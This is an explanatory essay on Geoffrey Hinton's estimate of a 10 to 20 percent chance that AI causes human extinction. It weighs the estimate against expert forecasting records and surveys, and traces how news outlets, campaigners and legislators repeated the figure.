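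Hinton's Nobel-winning work involves probabilities, but anyone can check them by counting examples. The prize citation doesn't mention forecasting or AI's effects on society. Linus Pauling, who won the chemistry prize in 1954, later told the public that large doses of vitamin C would prevent most colds. Few people alive knew more chemistry than Pauling, but testing his claim took trials on people, which found that vitamin C does little to prevent colds in most people.

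Someone can know how networks learn without having studied how AI might escape human control. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Hinton has thought about the subject a great deal since 2023, which gives him an advantage over a typical researcher, but he has less experience with it than people who have worked on it for much longer.

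Those people don't offer a neutral second opinion. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on Palisade Research's video interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading AI companies, gives two of their estimates of the chance of extinction. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50 percent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10 percent, a risk he considers absurdly high. Palisade, a nonprofit, found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are overrepresented. People also tend to take up safety work because they are already worried.

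### Neural networks and radiologists

Hinton's best prediction was that neural networks would work. He held to it for decades while most of his field doubted it, and he was right. But as evidence that he can forecast extinction, it has two weaknesses. First, we know about his prediction because it came true. Other researchers spent whole careers on rule-based AI with the same conviction, and people don't ask them for estimates like this one. Second, he was predicting what a technology could do, without a deadline or any claim about how society would respond.

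In 2016, Hinton told a Toronto conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence that "people should stop training radiologists now," the podcast Data Skeptic reported. He said it was "just completely obvious that within five years deep learning is going to do better" than they did, and compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down yet. In the fuller quotation in The New Republic, he also said, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

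The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers the "extraordinary confidence" of the statement, and that neither Bengio nor the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who were on stage with Hinton, objected. The five years ran out in 2021. A commenter on the online discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* calculated that the ten years would end in November 2026.

Radiologists have remained in demand. By May 2025 the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employed 400 of them, 55 percent more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The American College of Radiology expects the number of radiologists to grow by 26 percent over 30 years. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) puts their average salary in 2025 at 571,000 dollars.

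Radiologists do use AI, however. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than a thousand medical devices that contain it, about three quarters of them for radiology. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI rated the risk of each mammogram, and the rating determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The radiologists using AI found 29 percent more cancers than a group without it and did 44 percent fewer readings.

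Hinton admitted the mistake to the New York Times in May 2025. He said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that he now thinks AI will make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient".

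His defence is partly fair. He predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists, which is a claim about software, but his advice that hospitals stop training them could have been bad even if that prediction had been right. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures guided by scans and take legal responsibility for diagnoses, and doctors may order more scans when they become quicker to read. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so hospitals that followed his advice in 2016 would have had no new radiologists from 2021, while demand was growing.

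If the second line of the argument were true, Hinton would not have made this sort of mistake. He knew as much as anyone about image recognition and still misjudged what it would do to radiology in ten years. Estimating the chance of extinction requires a longer step, from the technology to its consequences for everybody.

Huang treats Hinton's failed radiology forecast as proof that people who warn of disaster have a poor record, but a single forecast is limited evidence. If "completely obvious" means 95 percent sure, a well-calibrated forecaster would be wrong about such claims one time in 20. An overconfident forecaster, whose "obvious" claims came true only 70 percent of the time, would be wrong six times in 20. The failure is therefore six times as likely if Hinton is overconfident to that degree as it is if he is well calibrated, which is substantial evidence but leaves room for bad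 luck.

Hinton's overconfidence about radiologists doesn't show that 10 to 20 percent is too high. Overconfident people give probabilities too close to zero or 100 percent, and his estimate is near neither. That overconfidence is a better reason to doubt his near-certainty that AI will surpass people, which is much more like his prediction about radiologists. But his recent error on that subject was to expect slower progress, since until 2023 he thought such systems were decades away.

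### How well experts forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has the best-known evidence on whether knowing a subject helps people predict it. Starting in the 1980s, he collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They typically gave probabilities for three outcomes, such as a country's economy growing faster, growing more slowly or carrying on as before. In the results he published in 2005, the experts did little better than someone who gave each outcome a one-third chance, and worse than simple rules that extended the recent trend. Specialists predicted hardly better inside their own field than outside it. Experts whom journalists often called did worse than less famous ones.

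That last result could plausibly apply to Hinton, but he isn't a typical case. Tetlock thought journalists favoured experts with a single big idea and no doubts, while Hinton attaches a disclaimer to his number almost every time. Tetlock's questions were also about politics, whereas engineers can be very good at predicting whether a bridge will hold because they find out when they are wrong.

That condition fails for human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call it "an extreme-stakes domain with slow accuracy feedback". In forecasting tournaments that began in 2011, Tetlock had found that about 2 percent of the volunteers were consistently more accurate than the rest, and he called them superforecasters. But their record was on questions settled within a year or two.

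### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, Tetlock, Ezra Karger and others ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics estimated the chances of various disasters. Participants worked first alone, then in teams of their own kind, then in mixed teams where each side tried to persuade the other, and finally they looked at another team's arguments. The organisers paid for good arguments and accurate forecasts. Nobody could check forecasts for 2100 in time, so for those they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

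The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Hinton's estimate is about three to seven times the specialists' figure and 26 to 53 times the superforecasters'.

Part of that gap comes from how the question defined extinction. The organisers defined it as AI killing everybody or leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive, so a takeover that spared a million would not count. Several teams gave low numbers because a machine would have little reason to hunt down people on remote islands. That is a sensible argument against extinction, but it isn't evidence that people would keep control of AI.

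Hinton also assumes that superintelligence is coming soon, and many superforecasters did not. After the tournament, the organisers asked some participants to suppose that machines able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the specialists' from 2 to 6 percent. Under this assumption, which is closer to Hinton's, the specialists' median was near the bottom of his range, but the superforecasters' was still far below it.

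Few participants changed their minds during four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, since they didn't risk being embarrassed by the right answer. They also found that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried other people were. Hinton lowers his own estimate to allow for what his colleagues think, so if he also overestimates their worry, he hasn't lowered it enough.

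Online comments under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* point out that half of the experts dropped out, and that 42 percent of the experts had been to meetings of effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction from AI seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. There are also reasons to doubt the superforecasters' number. One participant reported that a member of his group thought humans could not go extinct unless God decided on it, and another saw people give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

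### Forecasters who underestimated AI

By 2025 events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and on AI both groups had been too cautious. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the nonprofit that ran the tournament, gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
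| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The four results all reflect faster progress than people expected, so they aren't independent and we can't multiply their ratios, which would favour the specialists' view of AI by about 65 to one. The true figure is closer to the individual ratios of two to four. The specialists were also wrong, though less so.

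Someone who shares Hinton's worry could reasonably say that the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at only 0.38 percent because they thought AI would progress slowly, and it has not. That is a good reason to raise their estimate, but how far is much less clear, because it rose only to 1 percent when they assumed that very capable machines would arrive. The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the settled questions, which also covered energy and weapons, and how much risk they saw in 2100. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate on those questions overall.

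### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 results, from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal, about 15 percent of those contacted. Of these, 655 were asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" within the next 100 years. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 14.4 percent.

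A few very high answers can pull a mean far above the median. If five people say 0, 1, 5, 10 and 60 percent, the median is 5 and the mean is about 15. So "researchers put the risk at 5 percent" and "researchers put the risk at 14 percent" are both accurate reports of the same survey, and a journalist can choose the figure that supports Hinton's estimate or the one that undermines it.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. Grace and her colleagues asked another group about the same outcome without giving a date, and the median was 5 percent. They asked a third group how likely the outcome was to result from people being unable to control AI, and the median was 10 percent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. No one contradicted themselves, since each group answered a different version. But mentioning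 this cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine, and Hinton's interviewers nearly always mention it.

The public is far more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by the tournament team in which college graduates' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI were almost a million times lower when they first saw examples of very unlikely events. Grace and colleagues think experts with quantitative training would move less, but they also say that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting.

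AI Impacts ran its next survey round in December 2024, the month of Hinton's *Today* interview, and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent for the question without a date. When AI Impacts pooled all three wordings, 51 percent of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

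Hinton's range of 10 to 20 percent therefore runs almost exactly from the median to the mean of his field. This is good evidence that his public estimate is not eccentric, but it also weakens the case for giving the estimate special weight because it is his, since a survey of other researchers produces the same range. His own view, more than 50 percent, is unusual, but he has chosen not to use it as his public estimate.

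Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. Those who gave an estimate of at least 10 percent make up roughly 4 percent of the 19,874 addresses on its list, and nobody knows what the people who didn't reply think. Worried people may be more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that critics underrate its method because of misunderstandings. Portfolio also mentions a bias that could work the other way, since researchers at the leading companies publish less than they used to and so probably received fewer invitations.

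Researchers can think a disaster is possible without it being their main concern. Portfolio describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. In the 2024 survey, 34 percent of researchers wanted faster progress and 34 percent wanted slower progress. Opinion may have moved since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But that question is about policy, and a person could favour slowing or stopping development whether they put the risk of extinction at 2 percent or 50 percent.

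The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and tracks their accuracy. In the spring of 2026 it asked them about AI causing a disaster that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. Such a disaster could leave more than seven billion people alive, so putting its probability at 10 percent would not support a 10 percent estimate for extinction. The article's answer to whether AI will kill everyone is "probably not", though it describes the odds as worryingly high.

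| Who | Event | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI specialists, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% (median), 14.4% (mean) |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | No date | 10% (median), 18.3% (mean) |
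| Users of Metaculus, March 2026 | AI causes extinction or near-extinction | 2100 | About 3% (mean) |
| Hinton, 2024 to 2026 | Extinction, takeover or catastrophe | Varies | 10 to 20% |

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Growiec and Prettner, includes the figure from Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts. Estimates tend to be lower when the event is defined more narrowly. People asked about nearly everyone dying by 2100 gave 3 percent or less, and those who could count a permanent loss of power gave more. Hinton's number fits much better in the second group, which suggests that it is more typical as an estimate of takeover than of extinction.

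### Three winners of the same prize

Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton for the same work, so the argument from expertise applies equally to them. Bengio's estimate is about 20 percent, at least 2,000 times LeCun's, which is below 0.01 percent. A person who accepts Hinton's number because he is a founder of deep learning would have to accept LeCun's for the same reason.

Bengio explained his figure in 2023 to ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. He put the chance that AI would match human abilities within a decade at 50 percent, and the chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale at more than 50 percent. Multiplying these gives more than 25 percent, so he must have rounded down or allowed for something else. His figure includes deliberate misuse, which Hinton usually leaves out when he talks about takeover, and "catastrophic"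 outcomes, not only extinction.

LeCun has not published a calculation. Growiec and Prettner illustrate his position with a scenario they call "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI", but they warn that they chose the numbers themselves. The name fits his claim that engineers will make AI obedient and won't release it if they can't. Whether this happens depends on companies and governments, as does the second half of Bengio's calculation. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have no special knowledge of how companies and governments will behave, and an economist who studies arms races or an inspector of nuclear plants might know more.

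Hinton and LeCun also disagree about the technology. LeCun thinks language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, and if he is right, the danger is further off than Hinton believes. But they have had the same evidence for years and still disagree. Growiec and Prettner note that Field found experts dividing into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they can't. Which camp an expert belongs to depends partly on how familiar they are with the arguments about safety. Unfamiliarity can't explain LeCun's position, because he has argued about safety with Hinton in public since at least 2023.

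## How the figure was repeated after the Nobel Prize

In June 2024, Hinton gave METR both of his estimates, 10 to 20 percent and more than 50 percent, and explained why he used the lower one in public, but few people noticed. After he won the Nobel Prize that October, newspapers in several countries had printed "10% to 20%" by the new year, and in March 2026 the range appeared in a bill in the United States Senate. A campaign website and a speaker in the House of Commons used the higher estimate instead. Most writers copied the digits correctly but were much less careful in reporting the event the estimate referred to, its time horizon and Hinton's own doubts.

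### A rise that made the news

Hinton's answer, "Not really, 10% to 20%", meant his estimate had barely changed, which gave newspapers little to report. The Guardian compared the range with his older 10 percent and reported shorter odds. The Irish Examiner ran the same story, and smaller outlets that rewrote it made the rise steeper. Macao News' *AI’s ‘godfather’ thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years has become more* (2024) reported that Hinton had raised his prediction to "as much as 20 percent", and a few lines later to a 1-in-5 chance of catastrophe. It dropped the lower half of the range and replaced extinction with a vaguer outcome.

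The 2024 blog post *‘Godfather of AI’ Revises His Odds of AI Destroying Humanity* includes the words "Not really" three paragraphs below that headline. The newsletter Duo Discover contradicted itself in a single sentence, saying that Hinton had "confirmed that the risk was greater than he had initially thought" and then quoting him as saying "Not really, 10 to 20 percent". *‘Godfather of AI’ Demands Strict Regulations*, from a Malaysian consumer group, said he believed the chances were growing. As late as October 2026, DoNews described its article as being about an estimate that was 10 percent in 2023 and had "now" become 10 to 20 percent, although the range was by then 28 months old.

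An earlier quotation makes the comparison look worse. Today in the Markets reposted a Financial Times article based on an interview that Hinton gave before a lecture, probably the one at Oxford in February 2024. He said that if he were advising governments, he would tell them there was "a 10 per cent chance" of AI destroying humanity within 20 years, which he thought "would be a reasonable number". Hinton had therefore given the single figure himself a few months before the range appeared, although he left it out of the lecture. His figure covered 20 years, while the stories of December 2024 gave 30.

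The longer period matters. If a steady yearly risk adds up to 10 percent over 20 years, then over 30 years it comes to

$$1 - 0.9^{30/20} \approx 0.146,$$

or about 15 percent, the middle of the range he gave on *Today*. Someone could have said 10 percent in February and 10 to 20 percent in December without changing his mind at all, provided that the second answer really covered 30 years. Hinton almost certainly didn't do this sum, and his quoted answers on *Today* don't mention 30 years. But an editor with both quotations on the desk would have had trouble justifying a headline about shortened odds.

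### An opening line for other people's articles

After the prize, *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) used Hinton's estimate to introduce other experts' views. It opened by describing him as a Nobel laureate and "godfather of AI" who had given a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within three decades. The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, had asked five experts the question in the title, and three said no.

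The panel's answers are weak evidence against Hinton's estimate, because the experts answered yes or no and he gave a probability. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent could reasonably answer either way. The panel was also small. If experts in general were evenly split, a group of five would have a 50 percent chance of including at least three who said no. The article does show readers that informed people disagree, which most repetitions of the number don't mention.

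In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said publicly that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* pointed out that influential people had held similar views for years, and gave Hinton's 10 to 20 percent as the first example. It then listed Elon Musk's estimate of up to 20 percent and the 25 percent chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives to things going "really, really badly". The list makes these people appear to agree, though they may have been answering quite different questions. Hubinger was talking about extinction within ten years and Amodei about an unspecified disaster, while Axios gave no period for Hinton's range.

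### Copies of copies

On *Newsnight*, Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton about an estimate of more than 10 percent, and he accepted 10 percent. News coverage soon blurred the difference. NDTV opened its report by saying he found a prediction of more than 10 percent "not an unreasonable estimate", and further down quoted him saying "A 10% chance". 凤凰网, drawing on Business Insider's account of the BBC interview, wrote that he basically agreed with a researcher who put the chance above 10 percent, and named the researcher as Coxon. Axios attributed the estimate to Hubinger.

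"More than 10 percent" can be almost the same as 10 percent, but it has no upper limit, so a person who believes 11 percent and a person who believes 90 percent can both agree with it. Hinton has taken care to give his estimate an upper limit as well as a lower one, and the summaries left out the upper limit.

The deadline in Hinton's estimate moved later as others repeated the same wording. When newspapers printed "within the next three decades" in December 2024, it meant by about 2054. Snoswell and colleagues repeated it in October 2025, which moved the deadline to 2055. Common Dreams, an American news site, was still giving three decades in September 2026, the month in which Hinton accepted 10 percent for a single decade.

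Some of the confusion starts with Hinton. In April 2025, TechSpot reported his 10 to 20 percent as the chance of AI taking control from people. That August he spoke at Ai4, a conference in Las Vegas, and Digital Watch's *Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could destroy humanity* gave the same range as the chance that AI wipes humanity out. A writer who looks up his estimate will find both versions and have no obvious reason to prefer one.

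The articles furthest from the original source seem to be based only on other articles. The title of Shaw (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton warns Toast risk is 10-20% for humanity*, turns a joke about humanity being toast into what looks like the name of a hazard. In the article, published on 20 October, Shaw says Jensen Huang talked to Ezra Klein "last week", but the podcast had come out almost four weeks earlier. Shaw does keep the bus comparison and explains that Hinton was not trying to make a precise forecast.

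Citizen Portal's *Expert witness warns unregulated AI could pose catastrophic risk* (2026) is an AI-written summary of a Senate session. The site warns that it may contain mistakes, so it is poor evidence of what anybody said. In the summary, the chair asks whether "the 10–20% figure cited by some researchers" is an exaggeration, and a witness replies that the risk is probably "a lot higher than 20%". The witness's number was for the end of civilisation as we know it, which people could survive. The summary still shows how one man's gut feeling can be repeated as a finding by researchers in general, and then used as a baseline for somebody else's guess.

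### Campaigners who prefer the higher number

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The book's website has a page of quotations, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. The first is a single sentence from Hinton: "I actually think the risk [of the existential threat] is more than 50 percent." The page accurately presents this as his personal estimate, but omits the 10 to 20 percent figure he gave in the same session and his explanation for using that figure.

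The compilers had evidently seen more of the video than the sentence they printed, since a note on the same page corrects something Hinton says about Yudkowsky's confidence "earlier in the video".

Quoting the higher number is defensible because independent impressions are the right ones to combine, but only if the collection includes people who disagree. All eleven scientists on the page signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The page mentions Yann LeCun only for sharing a prize with Hinton and Bengio, and omits his estimate of less than 0.01 percent. An average of the page's estimates would reflect neither a fair sample nor Hinton's considered view.

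In a footnote, the site also criticizes p(doom) because a single probability doesn't distinguish someone who thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe from someone who thinks it can but won't. The footnote adds that even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone should be cause for extreme alarm. If so, the 10 to 20 percent estimate would have been enough to support the site's argument.

### In Parliament and Congress

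On 10 December 2025, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second chamber where members of the House of Commons hold debates without voting on the topic. Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that republishes the official record, has his words. He introduced Hinton as "another godfather of AI and a winner of the Nobel prize in physics" and quoted him as follows:

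"I actually think the risk is more than 50% of the existential threat".

This is the METR sentence again, in the jumbled order of speech and still without the lower estimate. Mohamed followed it with other quotations and told MPs that this was not scaremongering, because "these are professional experts". He had begun by thanking people for helping him prepare, including two from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. The quotation may well have come from them, though he didn't say so. MPs who had heard only the usual figure might have thought Hinton had become much more worried, but he had given both numbers in one sitting 18 months earlier.

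Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Congress on 25 March 2026. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading large data centres for AI until new laws protect the public. Its opening list of findings includes Hinton's 10 to 20 percent estimate.

The finding calls Hinton the "godfather" of artificial intelligence and quotes his estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance [for artificial intelligence] to wipe us out".

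The drafters give no date, programme or time horizon for Hinton's estimate, and they write that he "believes" it, a firmer word than he uses himself. His entry comes between Larry Ellison's prediction of constant surveillance and the size of a data centre that Mark Zuckerberg is building.

The list begins with the words "Congress finds that", but the findings in a bill are only its sponsors' words until both chambers pass it. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill of the same name in June. Anyone who cites the Senate text as an official American estimate of the risk would be repeating the figure with official backing it does not have.

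Sanders doesn't always use the number. In a post on X relayed by Kashmir Reader, he put the odds between 10 and 20 percent, but *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, from his Senate office, gives Hinton's warning only as "a real chance AI could wipe out humanity".

### What the repetitions kept

The table compares ten repetitions. Eight have a date, and the other two are web pages that people consult as references.

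| Date | Who repeated it | Number and event | Horizon | "Gut" or similar disclaimer | Adjustment toward colleagues | Nobel or "godfather" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | Irish Examiner | 10–20%, extinction | 30 years | No | No | Both |
| 30 December 2024 | Macao News | Up to 20%, extinction, then "catastrophe" | 30 years | No | No | Both |
| 6 October 2025 | Snoswell and colleagues | 10–20%, extinction | 30 years | No | No | Both |
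| 10 December 2025 | Iqbal Mohamed MP | More than 50%, "existential threat" | None | No | No | Both |
| 25 March 2026 | Senate bill | 10–20%, "wipe us out" | None | No | No | "Godfather" |
| 9 September 2026 | Axios | 10–20%, extinction | None | In general terms | No | Both |
| 11 September 2026 | 凤凰网 | 10%, extinction | 10 years | Yes | No | Both |
| 20 October 2026 | Shaw | 10–20%, extinction | None | Partly | No | Neither |
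| Undated | If Anyone Builds It | More than 50%, "existential threat" | None | No | No, but labels the estimate personal | Nobel |
| Autumn 2026 | Volunteer-edited online list | 10–20% and more than 50%, existential catastrophe | None | No | Yes | Both |

Nine of the ten examples mention the prize, the nickname or both, and four give a time horizon. Only the last, a public list of about 40 people's p(doom) figures, gives both of Hinton's estimates. It labels his 10 to 20 percent "all-things-considered" and his more than 50 percent "independent impression", and links to the relevant minute of the METR video.

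Some of the omissions aren't the writers' fault. Hinton doesn't call his number a gut feeling in any published quotation from *Today*, so the December 2024 stories had no such disclaimer to leave out. He explained the adjustment toward his colleagues' views to METR on video and seems not to have repeated it. Three of the ten repetitions draw on that video, and two of those leave out the half that doesn't support their point.

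Writers keep Hinton's credentials simply because "Nobel laureate" takes two words and gives people a reason to keep reading. It takes a whole sentence to explain that he privately thinks the risk is higher, but lowers his estimate because other researchers disagree, and that he says nobody can really calculate it. That sentence also weakens the story, so a writer short of space will cut it first, without any wish to mislead. Readers then learn how distinguished Hinton is but very little about how he got the number. This is the confusion between a scientist's opinion and a scientific result that Huang complained about.

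### Whether the number pulls other people's estimates

Even readers who understand that the number is a guess may be influenced by it when they make their own. People tend to give estimates close to a number they have just considered, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman published the classic demonstration in 1974. They spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for the percentage itself. Participants thought the number was random, but the wheel was rigged to stop only at 10 or 65. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10, and 45 among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

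Later replications support part of this. In 2014, the Many Labs project put four anchoring questions from an older study to more than 6,000 people in 36 groups, and found larger effects than the original. But its starting numbers were not random. It told some people that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York and others that it is less than 6,000 miles away. Both statements are true, and a sensible person could take either as a hint about the distance.

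The evidence that random numbers influence people's estimates is more mixed. In one famous experiment, students who first wrote down a high number from their social security card offered more money for wine and chocolates, but economists who later tried similar experiments found much weaker effects. Numbers that people merely notice may have no effect. One study found that diners expected to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17, but a team that repeated it in 2020 could not reproduce the result. Anchoring is real and often large when people consider a number that might be informative, but there is less reliable evidence for the wheel experiment's more startling implication that any number can have this effect.

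Hinton's estimate is an informative number, so a better parallel than the wheel is a 1987 experiment in which Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked estate agents in Arizona to tour and value a house. The agents got the same information except for the asking price. Those who saw an asking price of 65,900 dollars valued the house at 67,811 on average, and those who saw 83,900 dollars valued it at 75,190. The gap between the average valuations was 41 percent of the gap between the asking prices, yet few of the agents said they had relied on the asking price. Knowing a subject therefore doesn't remove the effect, and AI researchers who have heard "10 to 20 percent" for two years may not be able to tell how much it has influenced them.

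No study has measured the effect of Hinton's figure. A researcher could test it fairly cheaply by giving one group an article with the number, a second group the same article without it, and a third group the number with his remark that it is a wild guess. If the effect were as strong as in the wheel experiment, people who started from 15 percent would answer about five points higher than people who started from 1 percent. This is only an analogy, and estimates of extinction may be even easier to shift. The nearest evidence is the survey experiment in which college graduates gave answers almost a million times lower after seeing examples of very unlikely events.

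Moving one's own estimate toward Hinton's can be reasonable. Someone who has never thought about AI risk should take into account that a leading researcher puts the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Anchoring is the part of the shift that would happen even if the number were uninformative, and it is hard to separate from reasonable trust when the number comes from a Nobel laureate.

Hinton's interviewers may be influencing his estimates by suggesting numbers. He agreed to 20 percent when Nicholas Thompson offered that figure and to 10 percent when Derbyshire asked about more than 10, but he said 50 percent when Lazarus pressed him without suggesting a number. However, Thompson was quoting Hinton's own estimate back to him, and three answers are too few to establish much.

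### What the number achieved

Putting a number on the danger also did some good. Early in the *Newsnight* exchange, Hinton told Derbyshire that "we don't know what's going to happen", which is alarming if taken literally but drew no particular reaction. After he confirmed that 10 percent did not seem unreasonable, she said, "Wow… oh my God." The programme posted that part of the exchange online, as NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) shows.

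That week, Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, by Axios's count, and the reaction grew much stronger when Hubinger backed the warning and put the chance above 10 percent. Axios attributes the reaction to people interpreting such numbers differently. Inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but people outside hear a safety alarm, as they would if Boeing's head of safety announced a one-in-ten chance that its next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. Hinton says he gives the number to convey that the risk is serious, so the people who hear an alarm have understood him fairly well.

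The number does not explain all of this attention. Hinton had been giving roughly the same figure for more than two years without setting off a panic. The difference in September was that a senior employee of a leading AI company had said it. The 22-word statement of May 2023 contained no probability, but it made headlines around the world because of who had signed it. A percentage seems to help once people are listening, because it gives journalists something to ask about and sceptics something to attack. The phrase "not inconceivable" gave them much less of either.

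Some outlets reported the number carefully. 凤凰网, which relayed an American summary of a British interview in Chinese, began with Hinton's view that the probability is hard to estimate and quoted him saying that nobody knows how to give a sensible one. Srugim, an Israeli news site, said that such numbers are largely intuitive and do not rest on solid statistics. NDTV overstated his answer in its first sentence but printed the whole exchange. All three had an advantage over the reporters of December 2024, because on *Newsnight* Hinton gave the number and the disclaimer one after the other.
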